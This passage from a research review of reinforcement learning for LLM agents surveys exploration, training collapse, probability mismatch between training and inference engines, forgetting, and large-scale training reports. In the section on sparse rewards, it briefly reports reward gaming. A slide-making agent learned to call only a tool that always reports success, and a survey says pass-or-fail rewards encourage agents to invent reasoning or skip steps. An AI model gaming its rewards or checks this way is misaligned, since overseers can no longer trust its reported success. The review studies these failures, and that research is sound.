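They then trained the 2B and 9B models on their own thoughts and actions, using PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty. This lowered both models' regret, the reward they lost compared with always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the 2B model's coverage fell during the first 10,000 updates, but by 30,000 it was about 12 percentage points above its starting level. In a shorter experiment, this temporary drop would have looked like evidence that reinforcement learning reduces exploration.

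Training only partly fixed the copying. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the 2B model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70% before training, but the rate stayed high after long runs of repetition. Coverage also remained well below that of a good bandit algorithm. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each untried button the model chose raised coverage from about 50% to 70%.

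The chains of thought themselves helped exploration. Without them, all three models tried only 25% of the ten buttons, and reinforcement learning barely brought the 2B model up to the level it had reached with them before training. Copying examples did not necessarily narrow exploration. After supervised fine-tuning on 32,000 episodes played by the UCB rule, which contained plenty of exploration to copy, the model's regret was close to the rule's, whether or not the examples included written reasoning.

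### Does reasoning first reduce the variety of actions?

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, argue that reasoning before acting can hold back exploration during reinforcement learning. They call this exploration contraction and measure it with action entropy, averaged over the $k$ tokens of an action:

$$H_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} H\left(a^{(j)} \mid c,\, a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(j-1)}\right)$$

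Here $a^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th token of the action and $c$ is everything before the action, including any thought. Throughout the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, action entropy was generally lower with a thought than without one.

Lower action entropy after a thought doesn't necessarily mean less exploration, though. Suppose an agent decides to go left in half of its thoughts and right in the other half, and always follows its decision. The entropy of its action after each thought is zero, but over many attempts it tries both directions equally often. Zhang and Zhang argue that different thoughts often lead to the same action, but action entropy after a thought can't show how often this happens. Action coverage, which measures what the agent does, was higher with thoughts in the bandit games.

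The success rates are better evidence that thoughts can hinder the agent. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks completed with thoughts, then without them.

| Training | Model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.5B | 39.7 / 19.9 | 26.4 / 12.8 |
| SFT | 7B | 63.8 / 46.4 | 60.3 / 50.6 |
| PPO | 1.5B | 64.6 / 61.4 | 51.5 / 49.6 |
| PPO | 7B | 80.4 / 82.3 | 68.7 / 67.4 |
| GRPO | 1.5B | 72.8 / 83.6 | 60.1 / 62.8 |
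| GRPO | 7B | 77.6 / 86.8 | 66.1 / 72.9 |

Agents trained with GRPO did better without thoughts in all four comparisons, while agents trained with PPO did slightly worse without them in three of the four. If reasoning only restricted exploration, removing it should have helped PPO too. Part of the explanation may be specific to GRPO, such as the way it assigns the same advantage to every token of a long thought.

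Zhang and Zhang's remedy, ActRe, trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent writes its action and then a thought that justifies it. The system also samples the most important action tokens at a higher temperature, so less likely choices come up more often. In the second stage, the agent returns to the usual order and reasons before it acts.

With the 1.5B model, ActRe reached 83% on ALFWorld and 64% on WebShop, compared with 73% and 57% for ordinary GRPO. Without the first stage, the scores fell to those of ordinary GRPO, and without the second they were 78% and 59%. With the 7B model, ActRe reached 86% and 69%. But GRPO without thoughts did about as well on ALFWorld with both models, and better on WebShop with the 7B model. The case for ActRe therefore depends on wanting the agent to reason, which Zhang and Zhang say helps it handle unfamiliar tasks.

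### Tasks solved in many attempts

Training can make an agent more reliable on tasks it already solves sometimes, while it loses the ability to solve others. Pass@k helps to separate these effects. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

An agent that succeeds in two of 64 attempts has a pass@1 of 3%, but a pass@32 of 75%. On mathematics problems, earlier research found that trained and untrained models reach similar pass@$k$ scores when $k$ is large, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that training has done little to overcome the limits of the underlying model.

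Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT on the same 200 questions. The test included 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Each agent made 64 attempts per question.

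| Agent | Questions solved at least once | Different search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77 | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 81 | 45.5 |
| SFT | 73 | 14.7 |

The untrained agent had a higher pass@1 than the GRPO agent (36.3% compared with 33.5%), but the GRPO agent overtook it at around four attempts. SFT on examples from expert solutions greatly reduced the variety of searches, and the agent mostly replaced its own ways of searching with those in the examples.

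Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence for this is weak. The GRPO agent gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a question is beyond an agent, since an agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail every time in 27% of cases. The evidence that GRPO and SFT differ is stronger. GRPO solved nine questions that SFT didn't, and SFT solved one that GRPO didn't. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

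Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k on four benchmarks, but the gain depended on giving the model enough turns. On the programming benchmark DeepCoder-MT, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@8 from 56.8% to 66.5% with the full ten turns. With a quarter of the turns, it lowered pass@8 from 42.8% to 31.5%. This drop fits the decline in single-step quality they measured during training.

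The proposed remedy, BudgetMix, sets a random turn limit for each group of attempts, between 10% and 100% of the maximum, and tells the agent how many turns it has left. An agent with few turns can't rely on fixing its mistakes later. On the same benchmark, BudgetMix reached 45.5% with a quarter of the turns and 66.8% with all of them. The quality of single steps stayed stable or improved slightly.

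Most of these effects would not have shown up in pass@1 alone. Similarly, in Che and colleagues' audit of prediction training, the agent with the best pass@1 on ALFWorld did not have the best pass@64.

### Transfer to unseen tasks

The most worrying result for transfer comes from ScienceWorld. In *Beyond Policy Optimization*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on chains of thought written with help from larger models. They then trained it further with either GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The table shows success rates, including those of their own method, BPO.

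| Training | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 69.9% | 64.4% |
| BPO | 83.2% | 85.2% |

GRPO lowered success by 6.4 points on seen tasks and by 13.3 on unseen ones. The weaker transfer must have developed during reinforcement learning, because the SFT agent did slightly better on unseen tasks than on seen ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the sparse reward, which they think makes the gradient too unstable for complex reasoning. They may be right, but poor settings for DPO and GRPO could also have caused some of the drop in success, and their training details list learning rates only for their own method.

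BPO uses the reward to select training data. The agent attempts many tasks, the system adds only the successful episodes to the training set, and the agent learns to reproduce them. Wang and colleagues repeated this cycle twice on ScienceWorld. BPO does not penalise good steps in failed attempts, a penalty that contributes to likelihood displacement in GRPO. But the agent still learns to copy the bad steps in a successful episode along with the good ones.

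The comparison also favours BPO, because its agent trained on an additional set of increasingly difficult synthetic tasks before the selection stage, while the GRPO and DPO agents did not. This training had already brought the BPO agent to 79.4% on seen tasks and 79.6% on unseen ones, so selecting data by reward added 3.8 and 5.5 points.

Results on ALFWorld point the other way. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B:

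| Training | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 6.8% |
| SFT on the agent's own successes | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| SFT on expert actions | 84.9% | 77.6% |
| SFT on expert actions and written reflections | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| GRPO | 82.1% | 79.2% |

Here GRPO transferred well, and training on successful episodes was far less effective. The agent's initial success rate probably matters a lot. Wang and colleagues' agent solved almost 80% of its tasks before it began to learn from its own successes. This one solved about 13%, so it had few successes to learn from, and they probably came mostly from easy tasks.

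The fourth row suggests that copying reasoning can improve transfer. A larger model wrote the reflections, which explain why the expert's action was better than the alternatives. Adding them raised success on unseen tasks by 4.7 points and barely changed the result on seen tasks. The content of the chains of thought may therefore matter more than whether the agent copied them.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

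On forgetting, the evidence mostly favours reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on $M$ other tasks:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\text{accuracy before}_j - \text{accuracy after}_j\right)$$

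GRPO improved the target task with little forgetting. SFT caused much more forgetting, even when the training examples were the model's own correct answers. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model didn't learn the target task as well, even with five times as many passes over the data.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. With reinforcement learning, scores on older tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT on tool use, the model kept some of its older abilities at first, but lost them rapidly at higher accuracy. Forgetting therefore builds up as SFT raises accuracy on the new task, whereas greediness is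 present from the start.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They illustrated this with a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.4. Reinforcement learning can keep "4" as the most likely output and reduce the probability of the odd digits. If the SFT examples label the picture "8", the network has to change much more, even though "8" is also correct.

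The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose SFT labels that required the smallest possible change to the model, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so copying examples is not harmful in itself.

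Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to GRPO's use of on-policy data, which is text generated by the current model. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO had little effect in most of their experiments. SFT also caused much less forgetting when they generated new examples at the start of each pass over the data, which takes less compute than generating them at every update. Wang and colleagues' BPO similarly collects new successful episodes after each round of training, but they didn't measure forgetting.

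Most of these tests involved single answers instead of long episodes. The closest evidence for agents comes from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, which measured general abilities after Qwen2.5-7B had learned to predict observations in ALFWorld. The model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell by 10.1 points with SFT and 2.4 with reinforcement learning. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by 3.9 and 2.8 points respectively. Qwen3-8B, trained on customer-service tasks, lost much less with either method. Reinforcement learning rewarded these models for accurate predictions, so the results may not apply exactly to agents rewarded for completing tasks.

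## How much of the degradation sparse rewards and action-only training explain

Reinforcement learning reduces an agent's general ability only slightly, so the main question is why some agents get worse at the tasks they train on. Sparse rewards can be only part of the explanation, because researchers have repeatedly started or stopped a collapse without making the reward less sparse or scoring the agent's thoughts. Many researchers do blame the reward, and their argument has some merit. The survey *Deep Research* (2025), for example, argues that a sparse pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish a lucky success from good reasoning, and so encourages agents to invent reasoning or skip steps.

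### The argument step by step

The argument that sparse rewards and unscored thoughts cause degradation has four steps, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Step | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A sparse reward leaves many updates with little information about the task | The share of groups with equal rewards; poor results from training on low-variance Sokoban puzzles | Calculation and intervention |
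| Nothing scores the thoughts, so other forces shape them | Task gradients shrink with reward variance, while those of the KL penalty and entropy bonus don't | Correlation |
| The thoughts drift away from the agent's situation | Repeated or mismatched thoughts in Points24, Bandit and Sokoban | Observation |
| The drift lowers success | Thoughts lose touch with the input before success falls; GTR's corrections restore success | Correlation, and an intervention that also teaches the right moves |

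The middle of the argument is the least certain. In Sokoban, neither a stronger entropy bonus nor an added KL penalty caused template collapse, so noise in the task gradient is a more likely cause. Drift also doesn't always do harm. On some of the puzzles Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues studied, accuracy rose even though the reasoning had almost stopped affecting the answer.

Degradation also depends less on how sparse the rewards are than on whether attempts at the same task earn different rewards because of what the agent did. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang and colleagues, studied template collapse in planning, mathematics, web navigation, code execution and tool use. Its main example, Sokoban, gives a reward on every move. But if the agent attempts a puzzle eight times, making ten moves each time and never getting a box onto its target, every attempt earns the same total, and the agent learns nothing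 from the group under GRPO. A single reward at the end of each attempt is sparser, but it has a large variance if the agent succeeds about half the time.

Denser rewards can even cause a collapse. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent trained with GRPO to make slides earned a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. It ended up using only one tool, which reviews the slides and always reports success. Its average reward rose from about −0.93 to −0.24 as this happened. The developers blame the bonus and the lack of a KL penalty, among other things. *What Broke & Why* reports that simple per-turn rewards that don't match the quality of a tool-calling agent's actions can make the agent up to 14 percentage points worse.

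Almost the entire case against action-only training is that it doesn't score thoughts. Masking observations tends to stabilise training. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) shifted the gradient towards the tokens most relevant to the action, and reports better and more stable learning in four environments. If too much emphasis on actions caused collapse, this change should have made collapse worse.

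### When generation and training disagree about probabilities

One rival explanation, unrelated to rewards, is that the two programs training systems normally use give the same token slightly different probabilities. A fast inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the episodes, and a separate training engine calculates the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and add them up in different ways.

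Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe this mismatch with a ratio. If the training engine gives a token the probability $p$ and the inference engine gives it $q$, then

$$k = \frac{p}{q} = p + (1 - p)\,d, \qquad d = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

where $d$ compares the odds that the two engines give to the token. Suppose that the training engine's odds are twice as high, so $d = 2$. For a token with $p = 0.99$, the ratio is $0.99 + 0.01 \times 2 = 1.01$, which hardly matters. For a token with $p = 0.1$, it is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.9$.

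Some systems calculate PPO's ratio by dividing the training engine's probability for a token by the one the inference engine recorded. If the first is 1.9 times the second, the ratio starts at 1.9 instead of 1, which can distort training before the policy has changed. With clipping at 1.2, a successful attempt can't make the token more likely, because the ratio is already past the limit. A failed attempt pushes its probability down 1.9 times as hard as it should. Tokens whose ratio starts below 0.8 have roughly the opposite problem. Agents are probably more exposed to these errors than models that answer in one go, since they write more improbable tokens after reading tool output.

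*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best evidence that mismatch between training and inference probabilities causes collapse. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's, and compares it with vLLM on mathematics problems. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run began to degrade after step 280, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. In a GRPO experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. In one vLLM run, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped to nearly zero.

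Only the inference engine differed between these runs, so mismatch alone can ruin training. In the first ten steps of another vLLM run, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction, for example by becoming less likely after a success, whereas none did with VeXact. These changes closely resemble likelihood displacement, so numerical errors may contribute to it too. But all of these experiments used mathematics problems, so they don't show how often mismatch is the cause when agents collapse.

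The closest evidence for agents is suggestive. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to use tools over several turns. All four runs crashed with exploding gradients, and the usual fixes didn't help. Some runs used each batch for a single update, so stale data didn't cause the crashes in those runs. The researchers therefore suspected mismatch, but they narrowed their claims in a revised version.

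Agents also have their own source of mismatch. Software usually converts an agent's tokens to text to find tool calls, and some systems later convert the text back to tokens for training. Because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, the training engine may calculate probabilities for a sequence that the agent never wrote. *AT²PO* (2026) traces unstable training of Qwen3-4B on multi-step questions mainly to this problem and solves it by keeping the original tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for large-scale training, adds that rebuilding a conversation from text can also remove earlier reasoning or rewrite tool calls.

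Numerical mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Yu and colleagues found that tiny numerical differences can change which subnetworks a token passes through, which makes extreme mismatches much more common. Most of the small agents in this literature don't have this design, so mismatch may explain less of their degradation. It can still be serious, as the 1.7B model's collapse shows.

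Mismatch can also be partly a symptom. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and found that mismatch surged around step 300, as accuracy collapsed. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, although the two programs still did their arithmetic differently. The researchers suspect that large updates move the model's weights to values where small numerical errors have larger effects.

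Longer responses make the degradation worse. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gradient error, and this limit grows with the square of the response length. In their runs, the average response roughly tripled in length around step 100, which raises the limit about ninefold. After this surge, they halved the learning rate at regular intervals, which kept training stable with both a 4B and an 8B model.

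### Starting models, clipping and stale data

In *ARLArena* (ICML 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared several possible causes of instability in agents. They trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and mathematics with tools, changing one part of the algorithm at a time.

They first had to find a setup stable enough for a fair comparison. On ALFWorld, fine-tuning the model on its own best episodes raised GRPO's success rate by 20.7 points. A penalty for badly formatted replies added 7.3 points, and a KL penalty added 18.1. These gains are large given that GRPO eventually reached 62.4% on the task, and none of the three changes gives the agent information about which steps helped or whether its reasoning was sound. However, Hao and colleagues found with Qwen3-1.7B that better preparation doesn't always prevent collapse.

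Next, Wang and colleagues varied the clipping rule. Two newer methods, CISPO and SAPO, let a token keep influencing the update when standard clipping would have cut off its influence. (This SAPO is unrelated to the method of the same name for search agents.) GSPO instead clips whole replies, based on the average change across each reply's tokens. The table shows success rates, including those of SAMPO, the researchers' own method.

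| Method | Main feature | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard clipping | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 |
| SAPO | Looser clipping | 25.2 | 52.1 | 30.3 |
| CISPO | Looser clipping | 54.4 | 54.7 | 26.0 |
| GSPO | Clipping of whole replies | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 |
| GiGPO | Step-level credit | 81.1 | 56.6 | 82.7 |
| GRPO with filtering | No groups with equal results | 49.6 | 46.2 | 82.4 |
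| SAMPO | Whole-reply clipping, step-level credit and filtering | 92.7 | 77.7 | 88.9 |

On ALFWorld, the methods with looser clipping improved quickly and then collapsed around step 130. Gradients exploded, and the share of correctly formatted actions dropped sharply. The damage came mainly from failed attempts whose text had already become much less likely. When Wang and colleagues left these attempts out of the update, success rose from 25.2% to 76.9% with SAPO and from 54.4% to 78.9% with CISPO. A stronger KL penalty raised SAPO's success to only 48.1% and lowered CISPO's to 38.5%.

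This is strong evidence that the reward alone does not explain the degradation. With the task rewards unchanged and the thoughts still unscored, changing how the algorithm handled failed attempts was enough to cause or prevent a collapse. Step-level credit still made a difference, since GiGPO beat GRPO by almost 19 points on ALFWorld, though not on WebShop or Sokoban.

The filtering result suggests that groups without successes can still be useful for training. Early in training, whole groups often failed because of formatting errors, and the agent learned the right format from the penalty for these errors. Discarding those groups removed this training signal. Filtering worked much better when combined with GiGPO.

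Stale data was moderately harmful. Wang and colleagues collected more episodes before each round of updates, so the later updates used episodes from an older version of the agent. Success on ALFWorld fell from 60.8% with the freshest data to 52.7% with the stalest. *RTPO* (2026) argues that stale data, mismatched context and weak credit for individual turns are linked causes of instability. It also notes that agents that improve on short tasks often degrade as the number of turns increases.

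### How failed attempts interfere with successful ones

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li and colleagues examined how penalties for failed attempts spill over onto successful ones, as in Deng and colleagues' account of likelihood displacement. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and GiGPO. Let $g_j$ be the gradient that would make attempt $j$ more likely, and let $\bar g$ be the average of these gradients over a group of $G$ attempts. The group's average log-probability then changes in proportion to

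$$\hat A_1 c_1 + \dots + \hat A_G c_G, \qquad c_j = \bar g \cdot g_j$$

where $c_j$ measures how much a push on attempt $j$ also moves the group as a whole. For example, if a successful attempt has an advantage of +1 and $c = 1$, and a failed one has an advantage of −1 and $c = 3$, the sum is −2. The attempts become less likely on average, although the advantages balance.

Li and colleagues use this to explain the repeated surges in entropy they observed. As an agent settles on good behaviour, its attempts become more alike, so penalising failed attempts also makes successful ones less likely. Probability then spreads to stranger text. The attempts become less alike, which weakens the interference, and good behaviour recovers until the attempts are too similar again. In WebShop, failed attempts interfered more strongly just before a surge than after it, which fits this explanation.

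Outcome rewards help the degradation persist. If an agent repeats sentences during an entropy surge but still buys the right product, it gets the full reward, and training reinforces the repetition. Li and colleagues found that such habits often remained after entropy fell.

Their remedy, SEAL, trains a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at each token to predict whether the attempt succeeded. This encourages the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently. On WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B collapsed to a success rate of 0% with GRPO but reached 79.7% with SEAL. Gains were smaller where GRPO already worked. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, average success on ALFWorld rose from 81.0% to 83.8%.

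SEAL gives every token in an attempt the same label, so it adds no information about which steps helped. Preventing the Llama collapse therefore didn't require a more detailed reward. GiGPO, which compares individual steps, also avoided the collapse and reached 75.0% without SEAL. The sparse reward probably made the collapse possible, and either better credit assignment or less interference was enough to prevent it.

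*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines another way for penalties to outweigh rewards. Failing agents often retry their tools, so failed attempts tend to contain more tool calls than successful ones. Suppose a successful attempt with two calls has an advantage of +1 and a failed one with six calls has an advantage of −1. If every call counts equally, tool calls receive a total of −4, even if most of them were reasonable. The sparse reward is part of the problem, because accurate rewards for individual calls would remove the imbalance.

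### Vision-language agents that improve under sparse rewards

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* provides the clearest counterexample for vision-language agents. After 150 steps of GRPO training with mostly sparse rewards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's success rate rose from 1.6% to 81.3% on EzPoints, from 15.6% to 78.1% on FrozenLake and from 13.5% to 80.4% on Sokoban.

The agents' accuracy in answering questions about the images, such as how many holes a FrozenLake map contains, also rose by up to about 11 percentage points. Fine-tuning on 2,400 expert episodes per environment produced no such improvement, even though those episodes included written reasoning.

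To find out what had changed, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the answers from different parts of the network. Accuracy stayed about the same for the vision encoder, which processes the image first, but rose from 47.9% to 63.6% on Sokoban in a middle layer of the language model. The agent had apparently learned to make better use of visual information it already had. This interpretation is consistent with a further result, in which making the untrained model pay more attention to the image raised its accuracy on the FrozenLake questions from 28.9% to 33.9%.

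These results show that sparse rewards do not always weaken an agent's connection to what it sees. But the training differed in several ways from the Points24 runs in which Wei and colleagues observed thought collapse.

| | Agents that improved | Points24 agents that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA 7B and 13B; Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO |
| Turn limit | 3 on FrozenLake, 5 on EzPoints, variable on Sokoban | 20 |
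| Penalty for an illegal move | 0.1 on EzPoints and Sokoban | 1 |
| Reward or penalty for format | Yes | Not in the original PPO method |

Episode length is probably the most important difference. PPO also worked well on short card games, including with LLaVA. Model choice is a less likely explanation, because the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B collapsed on Points24. The algorithm and the size of the penalties could both matter, but no experiment separates their effects.

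Rewards on EzPoints were also less sparse than successes, because the agent earned 0.1 for well-formed replies and lost 0.1 for invalid actions. At a success rate of 1.6%, all eight attempts in a group have the same outcome about 88% of the time, so these small rewards probably provided much of the early training signal. The image questions tested perception, not the thoughts written during play, so better answers don't show that those thoughts stayed accurate.

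### Reports from large-scale training

Large models train successfully with similar rewards. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the company Z.ai, reports stable and significant gains from training with pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning with tools. In a later stage for coding and search agents, the developers used GRPO-style comparisons between attempts and excluded the environment's text from the loss.

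The most dramatic failure in the report had a numerical cause. One component of GLM-5 selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. When this selection was nondeterministic, meaning the same input could give different results, performance fell drastically after only a few training steps and entropy dropped sharply. Making the selection deterministic fixed the problem.

Z.ai's developers also took precautions against several of the other causes. They kept the agent's original tokens, excluded tokens whose probability had changed too much since generation, and discarded episodes from versions of the model that were too old. They removed attempts that failed because the test environment crashed. According to the report, successive stages of reinforcement learning can still erode earlier abilities, so the developers ended training with distillation from the final models of the earlier stages.

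NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes GRPO training on terminal, software, search and office tasks, again with additional stability measures. The training used a batch size of 8,192, with 16 attempts per task. That is at least 64 times the 128-episode batches in *RAGEN-2*'s main Sokoban experiments, which would reduce gradient noise by a factor of eight or more, other things being equal. Large batches may therefore protect large models from some of the failures seen in small experiments. *MOLT* (2026) also reports stable learning in a 30-billion-parameter tool agent and in an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen.

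Rewards in large-scale training aren't always purely sparse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Kimi K2.5 learned to divide work among other agents. Its reward combined the task result with bonuses for working in parallel and for making sure the other agents finished. The developers gradually reduced these bonuses to zero, leaving only the task result. The bonuses help the agent while successes are rare, and phasing them out limits its opportunity to exploit them later.

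Large systems can also degrade in ways that ordinary monitoring doesn't detect. Microsoft (2026) found that in long production runs, updates became increasingly extreme in text that followed tool output, while the average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence remained stable. Template collapse is also hard to see in rewards and entropy. Stable training curves are therefore only weak evidence that large agents' thoughts still depend on what they observe, though they are good evidence that the agents can keep improving under sparse rewards.
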